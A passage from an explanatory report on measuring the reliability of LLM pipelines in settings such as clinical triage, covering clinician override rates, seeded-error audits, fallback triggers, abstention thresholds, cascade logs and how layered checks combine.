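2. If the clinician changes the record, the model checks it again and returns a new colour.
3. If the last colour in any category is red, the visit counts as left in red.

At first, this rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing the alerts had made little difference. Korom and colleagues list three possible reasons: clinicians weren't seeing the alerts, weren't reading them, or were choosing not to act. Penda found that slow software often delivered the advice too late. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. In either case, the clinician could leave an alert unresolved without disagreeing with it.

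Penda made the software faster, coached its staff and showed clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

Shadow mode made these figures much easier to interpret. In the group that saw no alerts, 45% to 50% of visits started in red but only 40% ended in red, so some problems were resolved without an alert, perhaps because clinicians added to their notes later. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that started in red fell from 45% to 35% over the study. Part of the improvement therefore came from there being fewer alerts to resolve.

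To see whether the colours reflected the quality of care, 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool:

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in the tests ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

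Visits with unresolved red alerts about diagnosis or treatment had more errors in those areas than green visits, but a third of green visits also had treatment errors. Unresolved red alerts about tests were not clearly linked to more errors.

In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors, 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, and 10% fewer in ordering tests. In the first month, when they left most alerts unresolved, they made only 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors, differences small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that the benefit depended on clinicians acting on the advice.

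But the raters saw only the notes, and a clinician who wants a better ranking can sometimes clear an alert by writing a fuller note. The raters also agreed only modestly about whether a visit contained an error, with agreement scores between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and helped analyse it.

### Better notes without clear benefits for patients

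A later randomised trial of the tool analysed outcomes for 9,347 patients at 16 Penda clinics (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which could mislead because the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. The trial found no evidence of better patient outcomes, but it can't rule out a modest benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the broadcaster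 that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Experts rated clinicians' notes, including the diagnoses and treatment plans, as better when the clinicians had the tool. Advice can therefore improve what clinicians write without measurably affecting their patients' health, at least over 14 days.

The trial also shows that an override rate can greatly overstate how much advice is bad. A panel reviewed the advice behind 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of it as safe and appropriate, 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate, and the rest as neutral. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The override rate is therefore 23.2%, or 80.5% if partly following the advice counts as an override. Both figures are far above the 4.2% of advice that the panel rated as unsafe or inappropriate.

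Clinicians rejected 232 pieces of advice. The panel rated all but 82 pieces of advice as safe and appropriate, so at least 150 of the rejections were of advice that it rated safe and appropriate. Clinicians may have had good reasons for some of these rejections, such as a patient refusing a test, but the panel judged that 71.6% of their decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

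### The direction of the changes

An override log becomes more useful when it records what people changed. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, surveyed people in five regions of India about everyday customs, such as gifts for new parents. GPT-4o made a first assessment of whether the answers agreed, and two human annotators checked every case:

| Question | Cases | Overrides | Changed to "agree" | Changed to "don't agree" |
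|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do at least four of the five people from a region agree? | 2,540 | 194 (7.6%) | 96 | 98 |
| Do two regions agree? | 2,197 | 636 (28.9%) | 2 | 634 |
| Do all five regions agree? | 106 | 26 (24.5%) | 0 | 26 |

Within regions, the changes went both ways and almost cancelled out, so the share of cases marked as agreement fell only from 63.3% to 63.2%. Between regions, nearly every change was in the same direction, and the share fell from 87.9% to 59.1%. GPT-4o had a strong bias towards finding agreement between regions, which the override rate alone wouldn't have shown.

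A difference in standards may explain much of this bias. GPT-4o matched similar ideas, while the annotators required exactly the same practice, so they didn't match "silk" with "silk and cotton". If that is the cause, a clearer prompt might prevent hundreds of overrides. Similarly, if nurses change the urgency of 30 records and raise it in 28, the hospital should look for a reason the pipeline is rating urgency too low.

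The annotators saw GPT-4o's verdict while they made their own. They agreed with each other in every case, but this could partly be because they had seen the same verdict. If both accepted some of GPT-4o's mistakes, its true error rate was higher than the override rate.

### Measuring what reviewers miss

A hospital can estimate the missing numbers by adding *seeded errors*, records it knows are wrong, to the nurses' normal queue. The study by Biro and colleagues used the same idea. Suppose South seeds 100 wrong records and its nurses catch 45. A specialist then rereads the real records that the nurses overrode and finds that the nurses corrected errors in 4.5% of all real records. If nurses catch 45% of real errors too, the pipeline's error rate is about 4.5% / 0.45 = 10%, and 5.5% of records still contain an error after review. With only 100 seeded records, the error rate could be anywhere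 from about 8% to 13% because of uncertainty in the catch rate alone.

The result is useful only if the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Mistakes from earlier audits make better test material than obvious invented ones. Seeded errors should also be rare, because nurses who find an error in every fifth record will probably start looking harder. The software must remove the seeded records before anyone acts on them.

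Another method is a blind second review, in which a specialist assesses a random sample of accepted records without knowing what the nurse or the pipeline decided. In 300 accepted records, we would expect about 17 errors at South and at most one or two at North, so even this small sample would show the difference between the clinics. The hospital would estimate the overall error rate by combining these results with the overridden records, using the weights from the previous section. A second reviewer can also be wrong or simply disagree, as the raters in Nairobi often did, so a specialist panel may need to settle the differences.

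Nurses can also judge some letters before they see the pipeline's answer. Suppose they disagree with the pipeline on 12% of letters when they decide first, but change only 5% of its answers when they see those answers first. If the letters are similar, seeing the output accounts for the seven-point difference. The nurses may be deferring to the output (automation bias), or the output may be helping them notice things they would have missed. Comparing both sets of decisions with a specialist panel's would show which. Deciding first takes as long as triage without a pipeline, so a hospital would probably do this only for a random sample.

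Finally, the software can offer a short list of reasons when someone makes a change. The list might include a wrong fact, a missing fact, wrong urgency, poor wording, new information from the patient, and advice that arrived too late. Only some of these are pipeline errors. The software can also log whether the person opened the output and how long it was on the screen, since nobody will give a reason for ignoring an alert they didn't see. Reasons help explain overrides but don't reveal errors that nobody noticed, so the hospital still needs seeded errors or a second review.

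### The right to override in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Reviewers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and the system must help them stay aware of automation bias. The Act doesn't set a target override rate or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices.

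*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for LLM applications and found that discussions of human oversight often leave out who reviews an output, what evidence that person sees and whether they have the authority to overrule the system. Organisations will have to work out much of this detail themselves.

What reviewers see also determines which errors they can override. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that scores job applicants and gives recruiters a shortlist, leaving the final decision to them. Recruiters who see only the shortlist can reject someone the pipeline ranked too highly, but they can't select a good applicant it left out, so their override rate would not reflect that error.

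## Does the fallback work when it is needed?

A nurse can correct a record only after seeing it, and in many pipelines the nurse sees only the letters that trigger a fallback. Fallbacks take several forms, and each can fail in its own way:

| Fallback | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Call the model again when a record breaks the schema | The new record is valid but wrong |
| Default value | Mark the letter Routine | The patient is urgent |
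| Fixed rule | Send any letter that mentions "sudden loss of vision" to Emergency | The doctor used other words |
| Another model | Send the letter to a larger model | The larger model makes the same mistake |
| No answer (abstention) | Leave the urgency blank | Nobody notices the blank |
| Handing over to a person | Put the letter in a nurse's queue | Nobody reads the queue at weekends |

### Four things to measure

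To evaluate a fallback, a team needs to know how often it triggers, how often it fails to trigger when it should, how often it triggers needlessly, and how good the result is after it triggers. The trigger rate is the easiest to measure but is of little use without the other three.

Suppose two pipelines each process 1,000 letters, and each would get 100 of them wrong without a fallback. Both send 120 letters to a nurse, who gets 95% of them right:

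| | Pipeline E | Pipeline F |
|---|---|---|
| Letters sent to the nurse | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong outputs not sent (missed triggers) | 20 | 80 |
| Right outputs sent (needless triggers) | 40 | 100 |
| Letters the nurse gets wrong | 6 | 6 |
| Letters wrong at the end | 26 | 86 |

E and F both have a trigger rate of 12%, but the residual error rate is 2.6% for E and 8.6% for F. A real nurse's accuracy would also depend on how well people catch errors in the outputs they see.

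The trigger rate comes from the software's log. The other three measures usually require someone to label which outputs were right. Reviewers can label random samples of the triggered and untriggered letters, weighting them to account for their chance of selection. The software must also save the model's original output when a fallback replaces it, so that reviewers can tell whether the trigger was needed.

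A team can detect some missed triggers without labels. The fallback should run if a record breaks the schema or the model's server returns an error, and code can check the log to see whether it did. The team can also make the model unavailable in a test environment and check that every letter still reaches the nurse.

*D-Mem* (You, Yuan and Cai, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about long conversations from a compressed memory and, as a fallback, rereads the whole conversation. The paper tests two triggers for the fallback. One fires unless three attempts at an answer all agree, and the other fires when an LLM finds the answer irrelevant, unfaithful or incomplete. On 1,540 questions, they fired at almost the same rate, 24.5% and 24.1%. After the fallback, the answers scored 41.6 with the first trigger and 52.7 with the second on F1, a 100-point measure of word overlap with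 the reference answer.

The overall score was 53.5 with either trigger. The compressed memory alone scored 51.2 on all the questions, which implies that it would have scored roughly 32 on the questions that set off the first trigger and 43 on those that set off the second. Rereading therefore improved both groups by about 10 points, and the fallback scored higher with the second trigger because those questions were easier. These are estimates from averages with an older model, GPT-4o-mini, but fallbacks in general mostly receive difficult inputs, so their results should be compared with what the normal output would have scored on the same inputs.

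You et al. also ran the fallback on every question, which scored 55.3, so the two triggers missed about 1.8 points of possible improvement. A hospital could estimate how much improvement its own triggers miss by running the fallback on a random sample of letters that didn't trigger it.

### Coverage and risk

Many triggers compare a confidence score with a threshold, as READY's review policy does. Raising the threshold lowers coverage. If outputs with higher scores tend to be correct more often, raising it also lowers selective risk, the error rate among the inputs still covered.

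Suppose a pipeline would get 900 of 1,000 letters right if it answered them all. The clinic sorts the letters by confidence and tries five thresholds:

| Coverage | Letters answered | Wrong answers given | Selective risk | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 2 | 1% | 702 |
| 40% | 400 | 8 | 2% | 508 |
| 60% | 600 | 18 | 3% | 318 |
| 80% | 800 | 40 | 5% | 140 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |

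Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the *risk-coverage curve*. The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. Averaging the five rows gives a rough area of 4.2%. If the confidence scores were useless, the risk would stay at about 10% at every threshold, so the area would be about 10% too. If every wrong answer had lower confidence than every right one, the area would be about 0.5%. But the area averages over thresholds that the clinic would never use. If the clinic needs at least 60% coverage, it should compare systems only on the part of the curve from 60% coverage upwards.

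*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why the comparison has to be made at equal coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered. In its example, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all questions, the first model gets 4.95% right and 0.05% wrong, and the second gets 72% right and 8% wrong. These figures don't show which model is better at abstaining when its answer would be wrong, because the second might also be 99% right on the 5% of questions where it is most confident.

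Single scores hide this problem because of how they count abstentions. Overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, while the share of questions answered wrongly counts it as a right one, so even abstaining at random lowers that share.

At equal coverage, a method can have lower risk because it answers better or because it is better at choosing which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate the two:

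*r*(*c*) = *r*₀/*c* − *G*ₐ − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *G*_d

Here *c* is the coverage and *r*₀ is the error rate without abstention. *G*ₐ is the net number of wrong answers that the method corrects, divided by the number of questions it answers. *G*_d is the share of withheld answers that were originally wrong. At 80% coverage in the table, the clinic withholds 200 answers, 60 of them wrong, so *G*_d is 30%. The threshold corrects no answers, so *G*ₐ is zero. The risk is 10%/0.8 − 0.25 × 30%, or 5%.

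They used the formula to study TruthRL, which trains a model to abstain by rewarding right answers, penalising wrong ones and scoring abstentions in between. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, 84.3% of the answers TruthRL withheld would have been wrong. A confidence threshold on a model without this training did just as well, at 84.6%, when the confidence score measured how much the meanings of several sampled answers varied. It reached only 59.5% with a simpler score based on the probabilities the model gave its own words. TruthRL's remaining advantage was that the answers it did give were better.

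This matters when a hospital chooses a method, because training fixes the coverage, while the hospital can change a threshold later. Zhang and colleagues trained models only to answer accurately and then added a threshold. At equal coverage, these models' mean risk was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, though TruthRL did at least as well in 10 of 27 comparisons. All the tests used factual questions, so a hospital would have to redraw the curve for its own letters.

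### Right answers lost to abstention

In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) counted how many right answers a cautious system lost by abstaining. In the main version of the method, a model lists the information it needs to answer a question, rates its confidence in each item, and answers only if the average rating reaches a threshold. Şenol tested eleven models this way on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, then compared the results with those from the same models when told to reason step by step and always answer.

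With a threshold of 0.9, the models answered 87.6% of the questions. Wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%, and accuracy on answered questions rose from 86.9% to 89.7%. But abstaining at random on the same number of questions would have cut wrong answers to about 11.5%, so around 1.6 points of the 4.2-point drop came from answering fewer questions rather than from choosing which ones to skip.

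The models abstained on about 100 questions each. The always-answer version got 68.7% of those right and 31.3% wrong. Handing them all to a person would therefore take about 3.2 handovers for each error avoided, assuming the person always answers correctly. That may be worthwhile for emergency triage but not for sorting routine appointment requests.

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 also had little effect on coverage, which fell from an average of 94.5% to 94.3%, because most confidence ratings were above 0.7. A team should choose a threshold by the coverage and risk measured at that threshold, since a confidence of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right.

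### When the model has to choose the fallback

In many pipelines, the fallback is one of the options the model can choose. A model that routes letters might have one option for each clinic and another called "Other", which sends the letter to a nurse. *Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose that option when the rules require it.

They call their method the Paired Fallback Robustness test. The model sees an input, a full list of categories, fifteen regular options and one fallback that covers all the remaining categories. Each input appears in four requests:

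| | Fallback rule lists the categories it covers | Fallback rule covers everything without its own option |
|---|---|---|
| The right category has its own option | Choose that option | Choose that option |
| The right category has no option | Choose the fallback | Choose the fallback |

The researchers make the fallback the correct choice by replacing the correct category with an incorrect one in the same position, which keeps the number of options the same. The two wordings of the rule mean the same thing, so they should lead to the same choice.

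The test used 450 inputs from CLINC150 (user requests), 385 from BANKING77 (banking queries) and 500 from TREC50 (general questions sorted by the kind of answer they need). The four models each had about 4 billion parameters and specialised in choosing from a list. They handled all four requests correctly for between 18.2% and 81.0% of inputs, depending on the model and dataset. On TREC50, the results were:

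| Model | Chose the fallback when it should: categories listed | Chose the fallback when it should: "everything else" | All four requests right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-Decision | 59.4% | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| Kev | 88.0% | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| SemIf | 72.8% | 60.4% | 45.6% |
| JevK5 | 57.8% | 24.2% | 20.8% |

The models missed the fallback even when they seemed to understand the question. In a separate test, Intern-Decision correctly classified 329 of the 500 questions. On those 329, with the "everything else" wording, it was right 97.9% of the time when the category had its own option but only 23.1% of the time when the fallback was correct. JevK5 still missed the fallback when it was told each question's category. It made every regular choice correctly, but it chose the fallback only 71.1% of the time when that was the correct choice with one wording, and 14.8% with the other.

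Neither wording was always better. The "everything else" version made all four models worse at choosing the fallback on TREC50, but improved SemIf on CLINC150. Average scores can also hide changes in individual decisions. On CLINC150, JevK5 got the same share of inputs right under both wordings (55.8%, counting only inputs it handled correctly both with and without the option), yet a third of its decisions differed when the fallback was the right choice. The effect of the wording also depended on the fallback's position in the list. The "everything else" version lowered JevK5's rate of correctly choosing the fallback by 41.4 points when the fallback was first, but raised it by 35.2 points when the fallback was eleventh.

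Counting only needless triggers can hide a fallback's failure to trigger when it is needed. When Xie and colleagues renamed SemIf's fallback from "Other" to "None" on a set of TREC50 questions, needless triggers fell from 10.2% to 6.3%. But the share of inputs SemIf handled correctly both with and without the option also fell, from 43.8% to 22.7%, because it missed more of the cases that needed the fallback.

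In an alternative method, *classify, then map*, the model names the category from the full list. Ordinary code then checks whether that category has its own option and chooses the fallback if it doesn't. The wording of the rule no longer matters, because the model isn't given it. For Intern-Decision on TREC50, this method got 65.8% of the inputs right in both situations, compared with 51.8% or 21.0%, depending on the wording, when the model chose directly.

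However, needless triggers rose to 22.8%, up from 1.4% with the "everything else" wording. The model still put 34.2% of the questions in the wrong category, and because 35 of the 50 categories led to the fallback, most mistakes ended up there. For a clinic, a needless handover is usually safer than sending a letter to the wrong department, but it would give nurses extra work.

The test used small models on constructed tasks, and larger models may follow such rules much better. It also covered only known categories, so it doesn't show whether a model would recognise a kind of letter that nobody had listed. But a hospital can easily repeat the test on its own router, using letters whose categories people have already checked.

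### A fallback that never ran

A fallback can also fail because the software never reaches it. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at a large Chinese logistics carrier that recommends whether to approve or reject appeals over damaged parcels. Ordinary code applies a series of rules, and an LLM was supposed to handle the cases that no rule settled, which were less than 1% of the total according to the documentation.

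The real figure was 0%. A default rule ran before the LLM step and approved every case that was still open, so the code never called the model. Zha and colleagues compared the recorded reason for each decision with the fixed texts that the rules produce, and confirmed that none of the reasons came from an LLM. The documented figure described an earlier version, in which the LLM step ran before the default rule.

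They then removed the default so that these cases would reach the model. In the first test, every call failed with a server error (HTTP 502) because the software sent the calls through a company proxy that the model's server didn't accept. The error handler approved each case, as the old default had, so accuracy stayed about the same. The fallback looked harmless even though it hadn't produced any answers.

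After they fixed the connection, accuracy fell:

| Test set | Cases sent to the LLM | Accuracy with default approval | Accuracy with the LLM | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to develop the rules (993 cases) | 13.3% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 44 → 59 |
| Held out (1,462) | 15.6% | 77.3% | 74.4% | 59 → 140 |
| Recent week (894) | 19.7% | 76.8% | 72.5% | 86 → 96 |

Dividing each drop by the share of cases sent to the LLM shows that, on those cases, the LLM was right about 8, 19 and 22 points less often than automatic approval. About three-quarters of all appeals deserved approval, so always approving was hard to beat on accuracy.

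But accuracy counts wrong approvals and wrong rejections equally. A comment in the carrier's code describes approvals as irreversible, while people can review a rejection later. On the held-out set, the LLM made 81 more wrong rejections than the existing rules but about 39 fewer wrong approvals. If a wrong approval does more than about twice as much harm as a wrong rejection, the LLM was the better fallback there despite its lower accuracy. On the recent week's cases, it made about 38 more errors in total but only 10 more wrong rejections, so it must also have made more wrong approvals. That doesn't fit the paper's explanation that wrong rejections caused the whole loss. The auditors who supplied the labels normally saw the system's recommendation first, which may also have biased the comparison in favour of the existing rules.

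Sending only doubtful cases to the LLM probably wouldn't have helped. In a separate set of 139 cases, the rule system gave high confidence to 70% of its right decisions and 64% of its wrong ones.

In the carrier's failed run, no fallback call returned a usable answer. This suggests logging three numbers for any fallback that calls another service: how many cases should have reached it, how many calls the software made, and how many of those calls returned a usable answer.

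### Counting failures and abstentions separately

A single fallback rate can combine different events. Suppose a pipeline falls back on 100 of 1,000 letters in March, 70 times because the model abstained and 30 times because the server failed. In April, the model abstains 20 times and the server fails 80 times. The fallback rate is 10% in both months, but in April the server is less reliable and the model may be guessing more.

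*CascadeLedger* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a log design for cascades, in which a small model tries each question first and a larger one takes over if needed. The log has separate entries for an unavailable service, a call that the budget doesn't allow, a timeout and an abstention. Each count has its own denominator. The log is completed before anyone adds the reference answers, so later scoring can't change what it records.

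In one test with 128 mathematics problems, the small model's confidence was too low on 89, so the cascade sent those to the large model and got 41 of the 128 right. When the researchers made the large model unavailable, the cascade returned the small model's answers to those 89 problems, and the number correct fell to 27. A tight budget had exactly the same effect. Every problem still got an answer in both cases, so a check for missing outputs would not have detected either drop. The log recorded a service failure as the cause of the first drop and a spending limit as the cause of the second, and the two causes need different repairs.

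Hu and colleagues also scored the answers by what had happened to each request in a larger test:

| What happened | Answers right |
|---|---|
| The small model was confident enough | 84.6% |
| The large model took over | 72.6% |
| The large model was unavailable | 54.4% |
| The budget blocked the large model | 55.7% |
| A call timed out or needed a retry | 60.1% |

The small model kept the easier questions, so the first row doesn't show that it was the better model. The last row is uncertain because only 17 of 1,319 requests per run timed out or needed a retry. The table is still more useful than a single average because it shows how quality changes when a particular service fails.

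Errors in the log can also change decisions. The team deliberately corrupted the records behind 2,304 comparisons of cascades, for example by hiding a read of information that the system shouldn't yet have seen. Accepting the corrupted records changed the conclusion of 34% of the comparisons. Because they chose the faults, the 34% figure doesn't estimate how often errors in real logs change conclusions, but it is a good reason to test the log along with the fallback.

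### Handing over before it is too late

For the worst errors, a team may want a fallback that doesn't depend on the model detecting its own mistakes. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026), a review of LLMs in robots and similar systems, describes three kinds of independent safeguard. A validator checks an output before anything uses it. A filter changes an unsafe action as the system carries it out. A runtime monitor tracks the running system and switches to a fallback when a violation is near.

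In one study, GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks, and a program checked each plan against the rules and sent invalid ones back for revision. GPT-4's first plan was valid for 40 of 100 problems, and 88 had a valid plan after the revisions. A robot using this check would never carry out an invalid plan, however often GPT-4 produced one. It would still need another fallback for the 12 problems without a valid plan.

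When GPT-4 checked the plans instead, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones, so a fallback that depended on its judgment would have run for only the other 7. The program could do better because the task had exact rules. A hospital can write exact rules for some requirements, such as never booking an Emergency patient more than a day ahead, but no program can prove that an urgency category is right.

When exact checks aren't available, labelled examples can limit the risk of missed handovers. Samani and Atkeson describe KnowNo, a robot planner that scores several possible actions and keeps those above a threshold. Its designers set the threshold using instructions whose correct actions they knew, so that the remaining set includes the correct action with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks the user. The guarantee holds on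 average and only if new instructions resemble the examples, so it could fail when a clinic starts receiving a new kind of letter.

A monitor must also detect the problem and hand over early enough for the fallback to finish before harm occurs. Suppose a clinic must see emergency patients within 24 hours and needs 8 hours to review a letter and bring the patient in. The pipeline has to hand over any letter it fails to process within 16 hours. If it tries once, retries every 6 hours and gives up after the third retry, the nurse gets the letter after 18 hours. The log would record that the fallback triggered and the nurse chose the right category, but the patient would arrive too late.

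The pipeline can't identify which failed letters are emergencies, so the 16-hour limit has to apply to all of them. Waiting longer might avoid some needless handovers, because a server often recovers by itself. A team should therefore measure the delay from the letter's arrival to the end of the fallback, and look at the slowest cases as well as the average.

A fallback that passes these tests can still get worse later. Samani and Atkeson note that a system collects information only about the outputs it uses or checks. If it stops checking a model that has done well, it won't detect a later decline in the model's performance. They recommend continuing to check a random sample and sending some inputs to each alternative. A hospital could run its fallback on a few randomly chosen letters each week without acting on the results. This would confirm that the fallback still runs, and comparing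 its answers with a specialist's would show how well it handles both ordinary letters and the difficult ones it usually receives.

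## How are the layers combined into one assessment?

A hospital that has measured every layer has percentages with different denominators. The format check covers every letter, the override rate covers only the records that people saw, and the audit covers a sample of the rest. To combine them, the hospital can follow the letters through the pipeline and count how many reach each point and how many go wrong there.

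### Reporting rates in sequence

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested a sleep-advice agent this way. A user might ask how today's activity compares with the weekly average. The model turns the question into a database query, software runs it on data from a watch and a mattress sensor, and the model describes the result. The team used four metrics:

| Metric | Question | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
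| M1 | Does the query run? | All queries |
| M2 | Does the query ask for what the user meant? | All queries |
| M3 | Are the returned data right? | Queries that ran |
| M4 | Does the reply describe the returned data faithfully? | Queries that ran |

On 90 test questions, simple lookups and most comparisons passed all four. The failures occurred at different points. Some queries comparing two periods wouldn't run (M1). Some queries about "this week" included future dates, and others added up duplicate data from the two devices (both M2). Each fault needs its own fix, which a single accuracy score wouldn't have identified. The paper doesn't give the number of failures, and an LLM wrote the questions, so the test is better evidence of where the agent fails than of how often.

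Metrics with restricted denominators are easy to misread. Suppose 81 of the 90 queries run (90%), and of those 81, 77 return the right data (95%) and 77 get replies that describe their data faithfully (95%). A reply can faithfully describe the wrong data, so anywhere from 73 to 77 users could get a right answer, which is 81% to 86% of the 90.

The ambiguity disappears if each metric covers only the cases that passed the one before. If 75 of the 77 queries with the right data also get a faithful reply, the share of right answers is

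(81/90) × (77/81) × (75/77) = 75/90, or 83%

This multiplication doesn't assume independence, because each denominator is the previous numerator.

### Ten thousand documents

In an invented example, 10,000 documents enter a pipeline and take one of three routes:

- **Done by hand:** 200 records fail the format checks, and staff do them again correctly.
- **Reviewed:** other checks flag 1,300 records. Reviewers override 400 of them. They catch 80% of errors and never override a correct record.
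- **Accepted automatically:** the pipeline accepts the other 8,500. Auditors read a random 500 of these and find 10 wrong.

Reviewers overrode 400 drafts, which is 80% of the errors in the reviewed group. That group therefore contained 400/0.8 = 500 wrong drafts, and reviewers missed 100 of them. The audit found 2% wrong, which is about 170 of the 8,500 accepted records.

| Route | Documents | Correct model drafts | Correct final outputs |
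|---|---|---|---|
| Done by hand | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Reviewed | 1,300 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Accepted automatically | 8,500 | 8,330 | 8,330 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,130 | 9,730 |

The same counts give several rates:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Format compliance | 9,800 / 10,000 | 98% |
| Coverage | 8,500 / 10,000 | 85% |
| Override rate among reviewed records | 400 / 1,300 | 30.8% |
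| Accuracy on accepted cases | 8,330 / 8,500 | 98% |
| Correct model drafts, over all inputs | 9,130 / 10,000 | 91.3% |
| Correct final outputs, over all inputs | 9,730 / 10,000 | 97.3% |

One of the two 98% figures describes the form of all the records, and the other describes the content of the accepted ones. The 91.3% figure measures how much of the model's work was usable, so it counts format failures as wrong drafts, although some of them may have had the right content. The 97.3% figure corresponds to a residual error rate of 2.7%.

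Of the 270 errors that remain, 170 are in records that no reviewer saw, so even perfect reviewers would raise the final accuracy only to 98.3%. To do better, the team would have to improve the model or send more of the records that contain errors to review.

### Carrying the audit's uncertainty through

The estimate of 170 errors comes from only 10 errors in 500 records. The 95% interval for the error rate among accepted cases is about 1.1% to 3.6%, or 93 to 310 of the 8,500 cases. Adding the 100 errors that reviewers missed gives 193 to 410 wrong final outputs. The final accuracy is therefore about 95.9% to 98.1%, and reporting only 97.3% overstates the precision of the estimate.

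The reviewers' catch rate is also an estimate. If they caught 80 of 100 seeded errors, the interval for that rate is about 71% to 87%, and they could have missed between 62 and 162 real errors. Including this uncertainty widens the range for the residual error rate only slightly, from 1.9–4.1% to about 1.8–4.2%. The team would learn more from a larger audit than from more seeded errors. If it audited 2,000 accepted records and still found 2% wrong, the interval for that group's error rate would narrow to about 1.5% to 2.7%.

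These intervals account only for chance variation. If the auditors notice just 80% of the errors they read, the true error rate among accepted cases is 2.5%, and the number of wrong final outputs rises from 270 to about 313.

*AtomCite* (2026), a study of checking page citations in long documents, accounts for the uncertainty of a small audit in its results. The researchers checked a random 50 of 1,553 citations labelled as errors and found no mistakes in the labels. The upper limit of the 95% interval for the mislabelling rate was still 7.3%, so they calculated how their results would change if as many as 113 of the 1,553 labels were wrong.

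### Do layers multiply protection?

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, all three will miss about 1 error in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all miss the same errors, 100 in 1,000 will get through. The individual miss rates are therefore not enough to calculate the combined miss rate.

Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) make the optimistic version of this argument in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*. They describe HALO, an architecture from the software company FlowX.AI with six layers: answers based on approved documents, limits on what the software can do, verification, abstention, a full log, and monitoring over time. They state that the rate at which false statements reach users is the product of the layers' individual miss rates.

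Some of these layers have no miss rate to include in that product. According to the paper, the log only makes it possible to investigate a false statement afterwards, not to prevent it. Monitoring mostly protects later users, after the error rate has risen.

The paper's experiment covers two verification signals. One searches the source for the values in a response and checks the arithmetic, and the other is an LLM judge. On 2,700 responses from a public benchmark, the team measured how often each signal rated a response with a false statement as riskier than one without:

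| Signal | Ranked the pair correctly |
|---|---|
| Matching against the source | 64.0% |
| Judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 84.6% |
| Average of the two | 84.1% |

Adding the source check didn't improve the ranking. The pattern was the same with a different judge, GPT-5.4-mini, although a second measure of detection quality rose slightly with both judges. Răduță and colleagues attribute this to simple averaging, which gives a weak signal as much weight as a strong one. That explanation is reasonable, and rejecting a response when either signal flags it might work better. But the product claim depends on how many false statements both signals miss, which they don't report. They also acknowledge that the judge's errors remain correlated with those of the model it checks, especially on tasks with no source to search.

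The multiplication can be made exact, as it was for the sleep agent:

share missed by all three = (missed by A) × (missed by B, among those A missed) × (missed by C, among those A and B missed)

If A, B and C each miss 10% of errors overall and their misses are independent, 0.1% of errors get past all three. If B instead misses half of what A missed, and C misses 80% of what is left, 4% get through, which is 40 times as many.

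Later checks usually catch a smaller share of the errors that reach them, because earlier checks have removed the easy ones. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates the effect for a system that returns an answer only if every check accepts it. In the main example, half of the answers are initially wrong, and the checks never reject a right answer. Each check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and the verdicts of any two checks on a wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

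| Checks | Returned answers that are wrong, if checks are independent | With a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

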